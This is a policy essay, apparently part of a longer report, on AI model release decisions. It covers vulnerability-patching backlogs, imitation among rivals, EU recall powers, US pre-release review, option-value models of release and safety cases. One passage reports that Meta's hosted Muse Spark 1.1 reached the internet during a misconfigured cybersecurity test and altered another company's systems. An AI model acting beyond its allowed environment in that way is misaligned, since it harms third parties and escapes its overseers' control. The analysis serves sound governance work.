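Maintainers patched about three flaws a day between these dates, while about 21 new reports arrived each day, so the number of reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

The backlog may be less serious than these figures suggest. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers can decide a real flaw is not worth fixing, and Anthropic may miss some patches. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed duplicates before the November update, so the two columns are not exactly comparable. The figures include flaws found by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

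The security expert Bruce Schneier was already complaining in June that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). He was right about the patches, but publishing details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. Anthropic normally waits to publish such details until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available.

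Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that, when the details are released, outsiders can check that they match what it originally recorded. The fingerprint does not let anyone judge how serious an unpatched flaw is. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patched software into use.

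These repairs matter because a patch can make knowledge of a software flaw harmless, which is not possible with dangerous knowledge about biological viruses. An attacker can use the flaw only against machines that still have it, so even after a model has revealed it, the remaining harm can shrink as more people install the patch. But a patch does not undo an earlier break-in, and devices that nobody updates stay vulnerable.

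For a patch to help in time, people have to install it before attackers can find and exploit the flaw. Suppose a report waits w days before a maintainer starts work, and attackers get a comparable model L days after the report. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If users then need 45 days to install the patch, it arrives in time when

w + 14 + 45 < L

If L is 120 days, close to the shortest recent delay between closed and open models, the maintainer has to start within 61 days. Many reports have waited much longer. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports, minus any duplicates Anthropic has since removed, would still have had no known patch 164 days later.

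The restriction therefore gave defenders useful time, particularly companies that could repair their own software, but many open-source projects could not take full advantage of it. In October, Anthropic opened its strongest models to more security professionals through three levels of access. That should help more defenders find flaws, though it could lengthen the queue for repairs.

### Whether GPT-5.5 was an imitation

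OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the announcement of Mythos Preview, so it had very little time to imitate that model. According to Cottier, Meta needed 78 days to build OPT-175B, even though it was copying a model that OpenAI had described two years earlier. OpenAI was therefore probably developing GPT-5.5 well before 7 April.

The two companies could also have reached similar abilities without either copying the other. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its general ability to write code and reason. A competitor trying to build a better programming model could therefore make it better at hacking without intending to.

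The announcement might still have influenced decisions that OpenAI could make quickly, such as when to release GPT-5.5, how to test it or how much to spend on its successor. Rivals may also hear about a model before it is announced. Cottier mentions a press article that appeared 11 months before OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E and seems to refer to DALL-E or to similar early work.

A company's own dated records would be the best evidence for telling imitation from parallel work. If they showed that OpenAI approved GPT-5.5 and reserved processors for it before learning of Mythos Preview, the project could not have begun as an imitation. If they showed that OpenAI doubled the budget a week after the announcement, that would suggest Anthropic's news sped up the work. Interviews can help when records are private, but employees may misremember events or want credit for an original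 idea.

Technical details can also show that one team influenced another. EleutherAI used GPT-3's training settings, which is clear evidence that it learned from OpenAI's paper. A shared general method is weaker evidence, because two teams that read the same earlier research can easily have the same idea.

Researchers could also compare rivals' progress with a forecast made before the demonstration. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded this trend, but they appeared too close together for the comparison to show that one caused the other. The comparison would be more informative if, after April, several other developers exceeded forecasts in cybersecurity but not in other subjects.

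Kimi K3 is a slightly better candidate for a case of imitation, because Moonshot released it more than three months after Anthropic's announcement, which was long enough to change some training plans. But ordinary progress or distillation could also explain K3's results, and outsiders cannot tell unless Moonshot discloses when it made its decisions.

The influence on defenders is easier to establish. Anthropic says Project Glasswing prompted many other organizations to search their own code with publicly available models. Attackers could also have learned from it that such models can help find flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, but the announcement still gave attackers a reason to try the models they already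 had.

### What to announce, and when

The risk of imitation depends on what the developer announces, when, and to whom. Safety tests do not reduce it, because rivals may hurry to match results they have read about even if the model passes every test and stays on the developer's machines.

Developers have delayed announcements before. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months longer than it needed to, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. He thinks both did so at least partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model, and that the delays probably slowed other developers. A senior member of OpenAI said in an interview quoted by Cottier that waiting was uncomfortable because a competitor could publish first and take the credit.

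Cottier argues that developers should question whether they are in such a race. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published its work on GPT-3 and the benefits of scale, another developer would have taken about six months to discover the same thing, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. If so, OpenAI could probably have waited a little longer, although it could not have known this at the time.

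Silence is also risky, because it leaves defenders unprepared. Suppose a rival will develop a dangerous ability in 12 months, or in six if it learns that the ability is possible. If the first developer says nothing, defenders may find out only when the rival's model appears. If it announces the ability now, the danger arrives six months sooner, but defenders have six months to prepare. It could instead warn governments and the most important defenders privately. They might then have the full 12 months, but everyone else would have none, and a leak could still alert the rival.

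For software flaws, the case for a public warning is strong because defenders can use the time to protect their systems. Anthropic announced the ability, gave the model to about 50 organizations and kept the details of unpatched flaws private. It had also been discussing the model with US officials. UK AISI used its results to urge organizations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep logs. If OpenAI was already close to a similar model, keeping quiet would have delayed OpenAI very little.

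A public announcement is harder to justify if defenders have no quick remedy. News that a model could design a dangerous new virus might attract rivals and attackers within weeks, while a vaccine could take much longer. A private warning to governments and vaccine developers would be safer at first. But outsiders could not check the company's claims, and a government might struggle to justify new restrictions without revealing the reason.

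Developers also have commercial reasons to announce what their models can do, and Anthropic planned to charge its partners for Mythos Preview after their free use ran out. This is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, although Epoch AI's independent analysis supports the most important one, that the model was much better at exploiting flaws.

A developer could reduce the risk by disclosing only the details that defenders need. Defenders need to know what attackers may soon be able to do, when, and which systems to repair first, but they rarely need to know how the developer trained the model. OpenAI's disclosure that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning gave competitors a good reason to invest in the method but was of little use to anyone preparing for the risks.

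## The EU's power to recall a model, and rules that act before release

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can act against a general-purpose AI model that is already on sale or free to download. *Article 93*, published by the Commission, allows it to request that providers "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

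### The steps to a recall

The Commission's AI Office would probably begin by evaluating the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, and that a provider that refuses can face fines. The office can then choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Otherwise, it can request measures including recall, which is among the most severe. Although the term is "request," Lawfare describes this as a power to require action.

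Article 93 leaves unclear how much evidence the Commission needs for a recall. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk when its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. For a recall, the article sets only the general condition that a request must be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would probably argue that a recall needs at least as much evidence as a milder step, and that seems right.

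The Act also does not define the recall of a model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall only for AI systems, such as the products that companies build with models. Recalling a system means trying to get it back from its "deployers", take it out of service or disable it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that the definition still covered only systems after the amendments of July 2026.

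If the Commission applied this definition to models, a provider could recall a model without retrieving every copy, because the definition depends on what a measure aims to achieve. The recall would also cover only copies held by deployers, a term that in the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

### Recalling a hosted model and a downloaded one

Suppose two models share a fault that lets novices carry out serious cyberattacks. The first is available only through its provider's service. The second model's provider has published the weights, and people download them 100,000 times in the month before the Commission acts.

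| What the recall has to reach | Hosted model | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own service | The provider can switch it off | The provider can switch it off |
| The provider's download page | There is none | The provider can delete it |
| Other companies' products | They lose the model when the provider cuts their access | They keep the model unless they agree to remove it |
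| Copies on private computers | There are none | They keep working |
| Answers that users have saved | Users keep them | Users keep them |

The recall ends use of the hosted model, at least in the EU. Because Article 93 concerns the EU market, the provider might keep the service running elsewhere. It would then need a reliable way to tell where its users are. Anthropic had a similar problem identifying users' nationality when it suspended Fable 5.

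A recall can still stop the provider from supplying new copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The provider can also warn its customers and offer them a repaired version. Companies that do business in the EU have good reason to cooperate. Most people depend on a hosting company to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so persuading the main hosts to drop such a model could end much of its ordinary use.

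But Article 93 is directed at providers, so the Commission would probably need another law, or persuasion, to deal with a host that did not develop the model. The article may not cover volunteers who share the weights either, because the Act's definition of making a model available covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Any remaining copy can be used to make more, as with LLaMA.

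Delay matters more for the hosted model than for the downloadable one. If the AI Office spends four weeks in dialogue after a month of harm from the hosted model, the total harm is roughly double what a prompt shutdown would have allowed. If people are downloading the other model 5,000 times a week by then, the same four weeks add 20,000 copies to the 100,000 already in circulation. A quick recall is still worthwhile, but most of the copies it needed to prevent already exist.

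### Which models have duties before release

The EU's stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Offering a model for direct download counts as placing it on the market, and the rules apply to foreign companies that supply the EU, so they would cover a Chinese developer that offered a large enough open-weight model there.

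Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. They should estimate the computing power needed for training before the main training run starts, so the Commission can learn of a model months before its release. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most capable, but it must supply evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot avoid these duties by citing its safeguards, and that argument would be weak for an open-weight model.

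The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. If the processors that trained gpt-oss-120b averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, its 2.1 million processor-hours came to about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. The presumption might well miss this model, even though OpenAI considered its release risky enough to delay for extra tests. The estimate leaves out any other computing that the rules count, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

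The Commission also expects the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the best models improve. That keeps the rules focused on a few leading developers, but a model that can help a novice make a weapon does not become safer when a better model appears. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice worried instead about how many providers would face these duties. They had assumed only 5 to 15, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. Their statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of part of the Code.

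The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four main duties for providers of models with systemic risk: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and other security breaches.

Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source developers from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption covers only models whose licence lets people use, modify and distribute them freely. Moonshot's licence for K3 might not qualify because it sets conditions for some companies. The exemption does not apply to any model with systemic risk.

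### The Code of Practice and acceptable risk

Developers can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show how they meet their duties, although, according to the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that do not follow it have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

Companies that sign the Code agree to carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add protections and assess the model again. They agree not to proceed until the risks are acceptable.

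Each company sets its own limits. For most risks, it must define measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, testers have underestimated it, or somebody defeats the safeguards. A margin is a sensible response to the uncertainty in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, although the Code gives no figure for it.

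The tests have to match what likely attackers could get it to do, and may include retraining the model. Safeguards have to withstand attack well enough for the way the company releases the model, so a company that publishes weights should not rely on a filter that users can switch off. The Code lists holding back the weights at first as one way to stage a release.

Outside evaluators also have to test the model unless an exception applies. For example, a company can go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. The British and American agencies published their results for Kimi K3 one week after its launch.

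The signatory then sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision, normally by the day of release. The office does not have to approve the report before the release. It may let a signatory acting in good faith submit the complete report up to 15 business days late if it sends the main justification without delay. The delay matters little for a hosted model, which the company can still restrict if the full report reveals a problem. If the company has published the weights, the office could receive the test results three weeks after the model became available to download.

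When signatories to the Code identify systemic risks, they consider whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, but the Code sets no separate, stricter limit for releases that nobody can undo. A company could set one itself by requiring a larger safety margin for open weights than for a hosted model with the same test scores.

### Relying on an earlier assessment

Repeating every test for every update would be expensive and often pointless, so signatories can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply. They can also skip some work, including outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

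The earlier model must have completed the full process or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know that model in detail and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model has to meet three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. It must score no higher than the earlier model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. And the company must not know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

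This is a reasonable way to treat frequent updates to a hosted model. If GPT-4o's developers change its tone, they learn little by repeating a full set of biology tests. But a dangerous gain in ability would require a new assessment.

The arrangement works less well when a company hosts a model and later publishes the same weights, as Moonshot did with K3 after two weeks. The test scores are identical, but the company can no longer enforce its filters or control retraining, so the hosted version is a poor reference for the open one.

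Under the Code, the company would arguably need to complete a new full assessment before publishing the weights. Signatories agree to do this when they deliberately change a model in a way that undermines their earlier justification, and the Code lists the method of release as a possible source of risk. Requiring a new assessment would serve the purpose of this commitment, because the earlier justification may have depended on the company's filters and its ability to ban users. The company might still object, consistent with the wording, that it has changed only who can hold a copy and not the model itself.

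Small increases in risk could also add up from one comparison to the next, as they can with marginal-risk tests. Nothing in the Code clearly prevents this, although a company's fixed risk levels should eventually stop the increases if the company does not change those levels. Comparing every new model with the last one that outsiders fully tested would add a simple protection.

If signatories discover that the reference model was not safe, they have six months to find a new one or complete the missing work. During that time they can restrict access to a hosted model, but not to published weights, even if testing shows that they should not have released the model.

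### The US review and its exception for open weights

US President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 3 June 2026 calling for a framework for testing advanced models before release. Officials previewed the framework to AI companies on 4 August, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The reviews are voluntary, so companies are not formally required to show anything before giving people access to a model.

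In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because the government could respond to a refusal with export controls. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 gives developers a reason to take that threat seriously.

The White House does not plan to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The review is classified and examines what models can do in cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that customers will not know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass. There are good reasons to keep some cyber tests secret, since the details could help attackers,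 but the government could publish the threshold for passing, or at least whether a model passed, without publishing the tests.

Open-weight models were exempt in August, although officials told companies they were considering whether to include them. The exemption appears to cover both American and Chinese models. It is consistent with 2024 advice from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network two years after that advice.

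The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. The government reviews hosted models, which it can later order a company to switch off, but leaves out models that nobody can withdraw. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a hosted model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test that an outside company had misconfigured, and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after putting the model on sale. It plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If that version has a similar fault, Meta will be less able to correct it, yet under the exemption the model would not have to undergo even a voluntary review.

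Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to people who defend the exemption by arguing that testing an open model is pointless because attackers will remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true, but it usually takes more effort, and the developer may notice.

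Another concern, reported by Campus Technology, is that unpredictable restrictions on American models would encourage customers to adopt Chinese ones. This is a reason to make reviews clear and quick, but not to exempt Chinese models from them. MacCarthy suggests that all models, foreign or domestic, open or closed, should have to meet American safety requirements to enter the US market.

OpenAI has proposed a federal law instead. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it would incorporate state measures, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, and then override the states. The proposal would also strengthen CAISI, the government centre that helped test K3. A stronger CAISI could test models more thoroughly, though it would also need early access to the weights of open models.

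### How much evidence a block should require

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that open-weight releases should generally be allowed, and that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. A developer controls training and release, a company that builds a product controls what the model can access, and a user controls whether to deliberately misuse it. He would therefore place rules on all three.

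He compares this with road safety, where governments set standards for cars and separately test the people who drive them. Rules that cover only a model's release might burden small developers, leave the largest companies with less competition, and make other organizations dependent on those companies. To limit this burden, the EU's Code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

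Buytaert accepts that releasing weights is effectively irreversible and that release may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. Even so, he thinks a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country or website. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he expected that one eventually would be.

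Both conditions matter, but how strong the evidence has to be depends on what the government would do with it. The earlier condition for delaying a release, pD > b, weighed the probability and size of the harm against the cost of waiting. For restrictions that may only partly work, it needs a further factor, q, the share of the harm that the restriction would prevent. A restriction is then worthwhile when

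pqD > b

In the earlier example, the harm D was 500 units and the loss from a delay was 10, so p had to exceed 2% to justify a delay that prevented all the harm. If a permanent block forgoes 200 units of benefit, p has to exceed 40%. If a rival will soon publish a similar model, so that the block prevents only a fifth of the harm, the block isn't justified even if the harm is certain, because it prevents 100 units of harm and forgoes 200 of benefit. A delay that prevented the same fifth would still be worthwhile if p exceeded 10%.

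Buytaert's high standard therefore suits a permanent block much better than a short delay. He could fairly object that a government might keep extending a delay until it amounted to a ban. It would help to set a fixed deadline, after which the government would have to meet Buytaert's standard or let the developer publish. The Code's 20 business days would be a natural starting point.

His standard also depends on someone looking for evidence. If a government has to prove that a model is dangerous but nobody has to test it, developers have an incentive not to find out. The EU partly avoids this problem by requiring developers to assess the most capable models themselves. In the United States, according to Buytaert, Dario Amodei has supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Such tests are compatible with Buytaert's view that developers are responsible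 for testing, and would give a government evidence to judge before the weights are released.

It is less clear whether a block would work. MacCarthy also opposes a general ban on open models, but he would ban those that fail a safety assessment. He argues that a ban would make these models harder to find and run, because US law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He compares this with gun control, which he believes improves public safety even though some people evade it.

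The comparison is weaker for a file that anyone can easily copy, and the LLaMA takedowns suggest that making a file harder to get hinders determined attackers least. A ban could be more effective against models that need a cloud company's hardware, at least until smaller models can do the same things.

To address developers outside US jurisdiction, such as Moonshot, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. He argues that the exemption for open models gives away leverage that the United States could use to secure this cooperation. China also has its own reasons to cooperate, since people could use a dangerous model from either country against both.

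## Comparing the cases: which risks need assurance before release

Weights, hazardous help, collected outputs and the knowledge that a capability is possible can all persist after a developer withdraws a model. They differ in how quickly the developer loses control of them and in what anyone can do afterwards.

| | What persists | When it escapes control | Whether it loses value with time | What can still reduce harm | Earlier decision that governs it |
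|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Complete working copies | All at once, on publication or after one leak | Slowly, as better models appear | Takedowns, refusals by hosting companies, stronger defences | Who may hold the weights |
| Hazardous help | Plans, software and understanding | Answer by answer, though one can be enough | Quickly for a software flaw that people patch, hardly at all for biology | Patches, vaccines, bans on users who still need help | What the model will answer, and for whom |
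| Outputs used for training | Transcripts, and the models trained on them | Exchange by exchange | Gradually, as newer models give better answers | Bans on further collection, withdrawal of hosted copies | How much the outputs reveal, and who can collect them |
| Knowledge that a capability is possible | Rivals' confidence that the work can succeed | All at once, on announcement | Yes, once rivals would have found out anyway | Preparation by defenders | What to announce, when and to whom |

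Tse and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but cannot withdraw them once they are published. Economists have a way to estimate the value of keeping such a choice open.

### The value of waiting

Preserving an old forest this year leaves the option of clearing it next year, but clearing it is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this asymmetry strengthens the case for waiting when more information is expected. Claude Henry published a related result the same year. Fisher gives a simple version of the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

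A landowner chooses in each of two periods whether to build, and building is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what the land is worth if preserved (a) and if built on (b). An owner who waited can then choose the larger of the two, while one who has already built gets b, however low it is.

Waiting therefore offers the average of the better outcome, E[max(a, b)], plus whatever the preserved land yields in the meantime. An owner who overlooks the chance to learn would count only the better of the two averages. The difference is

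Q = E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b])

Arrow and Fisher called this the quasi-option value. It is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts cannot be worse on average than choosing before.

However, OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains that Q is zero if delay cannot resolve the uncertainty. Q can also be too small to affect the decision. The chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which Q mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world.

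Even a large Q doesn't always justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend Arrow and Fisher against the misreading that it does. They quote the original paper's statement that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which are then weighed against the costs as usual.

### A release decision over two periods

Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit in each of two years. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also causes 60 units of harm a year. The developer can release it now or spend the first year testing it. Assume for now that the test is always right.

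| Situation | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback is possible after the first year | 13 | 9 |
| Rollback is impossible | 8 | 9 |
| Rollback is impossible, and the test catches a dangerous model with probability q | 8 | 4 + 5q |
| Rollback is impossible, but a rival will cause the second-year harm anyway | 14 | At most 10 |

If the developer releases the model now, the first year is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4. A year of use reveals whether the model is dangerous. With rollback, the developer then withdraws the model if it is dangerous, so the second year is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the total is 13. Testing first gives up the 4 from the first year, and the second year is still worth 9.

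Without rollback, a dangerous model stays in use. The second year is then worth 4, like the first, so releasing now is worth 8 in total. Testing first is still worth 9, because the developer never releases a dangerous model.

If the developer waited a year without testing, it would face the same gamble in the second year, worth 4. Testing removes a 10% chance of a net loss of 50, which raises the value of waiting to 9, so the quasi-option value is 5. A developer that ignored the value of this information would compare 8 for releasing now with 4 for waiting, and release immediately.

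A real test can miss a dangerous model. If it catches one with probability q, the chance of releasing a dangerous model is 0.1 × (1 − q), and each such release costs 50. Testing first is therefore worth

9 − 5(1 − q) = 4 + 5q

This exceeds 8 only when q is above 0.8. A test that catches half of all dangerous models would be worth 6.5, so the developer would do better to release at once. If the test also rejected some safe models, it would have to catch even more of the dangerous ones. Nobody knows whether the worst-case tests of 2025 and 2026 catch 80% of dangerous models.

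These figures count harm to everyone, but a company may count only part of it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes this possibility in a mathematical model of release decisions. In the example, a company that counted half of the harm would value an immediate, irreversible release at 20 − 6 = 14 and a perfect test at 9. It would have to count more than about 92% of the harm for testing to be in its own interest. Legal duties to test can therefore be useful even when companies know the risks and calculate correctly.

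### Learning from use

Some information comes only from using a model. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. If only development can provide the information, the case for some development is stronger. They thought separate research could answer most environmental questions.

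A developer can use a hosted release to look for danger before publishing the weights. It offers the model through its own service for the first year and publishes the weights in the second if no danger has appeared. If hosted use reliably reveals danger, this is worth 13 units, the same as releasing with rollback. Even if hosting brought only 8 units of benefit in the first year because some users need their own copy, the total would be 11, still better than testing alone.

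This works for faults that users or the developer will notice, but not if a year of hosted access gives an attacker everything they need, because the harm then continues after the developer withdraws the model. In that case, releasing now is worth at most 8 even for a hosted model, and a perfect test is again the better option.

Developers might also postpone safety research because stronger models could help them do it faster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the hazard in this choice as h × e^(−S), where h depends on how capable models are and S is the amount of safety knowledge. Each unit of knowledge cuts the hazard by about 63%, but only after someone acquires it. The paper concludes that a later pause for research is better than an earlier one only if research has become more productive and early knowledge would have lost some of its value. Even then, the extra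 protection has to outweigh the risk people face in the meantime.

### When a rival would cause the harm anyway

The last row of the table covers the case where a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the second year. The developer leaves the second-year harm out of its calculation because that harm will happen whatever the developer does. Releasing now is worth 4 in the first year and 10 in the second, for a total of 14. Waiting is worth at most 10, which the developer gets by releasing in the second year whatever the test finds. The test has no value because withholding a dangerous model would not prevent the second-year harm.

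The calculation is correct if the assumption is true, but it fails when every developer relies on that assumption. Suppose two developers have versions of the same model, so either both are dangerous or neither is. They compete for the same users, and the total benefit and harm are the same whether one or both release. Each leaves out the second-year harm because it assumes the other will cause it anyway, so both release now. The expected harm of 6 units remains, so their combined net benefit is 14 − 6 = 8 units. If both had tested, it would have been 9.

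Two rival developers can both release immediately even if neither is reckless. Each will release if it expects the other to, but if it expects the other to wait, it faces the same choice as in the case without rollback, where a perfect test is better than immediate release. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so a commitment that rivals can verify could change the outcome without changing anyone's values.

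The result depends on users finding the two models nearly interchangeable. If the second model added another 10 units of benefit a year and no more harm, the two developers together would do better by releasing. But models different enough to each provide that much benefit may also help attackers in different ways.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found similar reasoning in company policies. As of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models when judging risk. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some policies allowed a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor's similarly capable model had weaker ones.

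For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that this reasoning needs: attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely. Accidents are different because, for example, bad health advice does more harm as more people receive it.

Modest errors in judging these conditions would not change the answer in the example. Releasing now is still better than running a perfect test first unless the developer's own model would add more than five-sixths of the second-year harm. The collective result is therefore the more serious objection, because it applies even when each developer has judged its rival correctly.

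OpenAI's framework included some protection against a race to the bottom. The company had to confirm the competitor's position rigorously, announce any change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. That last rule would prevent developers from undercutting one another if they all followed it, but a single developer that ignored it could still lead the others to lower their safeguards towards its own level. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who could veto a decision.

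### Frequent releases

A small risk per release can become a large risk over a year. If each release has a chance p of an irreversible failure and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n releases is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the yearly chance is about 11% for 12 monthly releases and 23% for 26 fortnightly ones. Releasing more often therefore requires more confidence in each release. To keep the yearly chance at 1%, a developer would have to reduce p to about 0.08% for monthly releases and 0.04% for fortnightly ones.

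A good record cannot provide that confidence, because a developer would need roughly 3,600 releases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that p, the chance that a release fails, is below 0.08%. The developer has to argue instead from how the model works, what tests have found and how people will gain access to it.

Successive releases often share a base model, training data and tests, so their risks are not fully independent. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a shared flaw that makes every release fail, and each release also has its own 0.5% chance of failing. The risk per release is still about 1%, but the chance of at least one failure in 12 releases is about 6%, compared with 11% if the releases were independent. If the whole 1% risk came from a shared flaw, the chance of at least one failure would stay at 1% however many releases there were.

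If failures are correlated across releases, a year with at least one failure is less likely, but such a year can be worse because one mistake may affect every release. If the mistake is in the tests, each new version passes for the same wrong reason. Several developers using the same tests could also miss the same danger. An occasional assessment by different people using different methods would reduce this risk more than another run of the usual tests.

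Most updates carry far less than a 1% risk of irreversible failure. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models release timing as a choice between frequent, reversible patches and rarer steps that are harder to undo, with a quiet period before a major step. The model explains why companies might behave this way out of self-interest, but it doesn't establish that they are careful enough. It does support lighter rules for reversible updates than for publishing weights.

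### When an earlier assessment still applies

Developers increasingly set out their reasons for a release in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Much of a safety case can carry over to the next model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests standardizing argument templates for use by several developers or across several versions of a model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates that developers can reuse and combine.

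Reusing the form of an argument is safer than reusing its conclusion. A template might require evidence that novices cannot use the model to make a weapon. That requirement stays the same from version to version, but the evidence may change. A test result for one model supports a claim about its successor only if nothing that affects the result has changed.

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training methods, architecture, ability to use tools or method of release. This rule is more useful than one based on version numbers, because a developer can label a major change as a minor version. It also covers a hosted model whose weights the developer later publishes, a case where the EU's Code is open to interpretation.

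Small changes can still make an old assessment unreliable. If each update has a 2% chance of breaking one of the assessment's assumptions unnoticed, the chance that they all still hold after 12 updates is about 78%. Developers should therefore limit how many updates can rely on one full assessment. Public scrutiny may not catch the problem either, because signatories to the EU's Code need not publish safety summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

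A safety case can also become outdated when the model has not changed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as an ongoing process, because attackers find new methods and other steps towards causing harm may become easier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for attention to risk throughout a system's life, not only at deployment. Keeping a safety case current is hard when models change quickly. *A Structured Approach* mentions the volume of new evidence, the difficulty of updating the argument automatically and the lack of common standards.

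If monitoring undermines an argument about a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can strengthen them or restrict access. After publishing weights, the developer can still revise the safety case but can't change the copies people have already downloaded, so the original argument needs a margin for later improvements in attack methods.

### Sorting the risks

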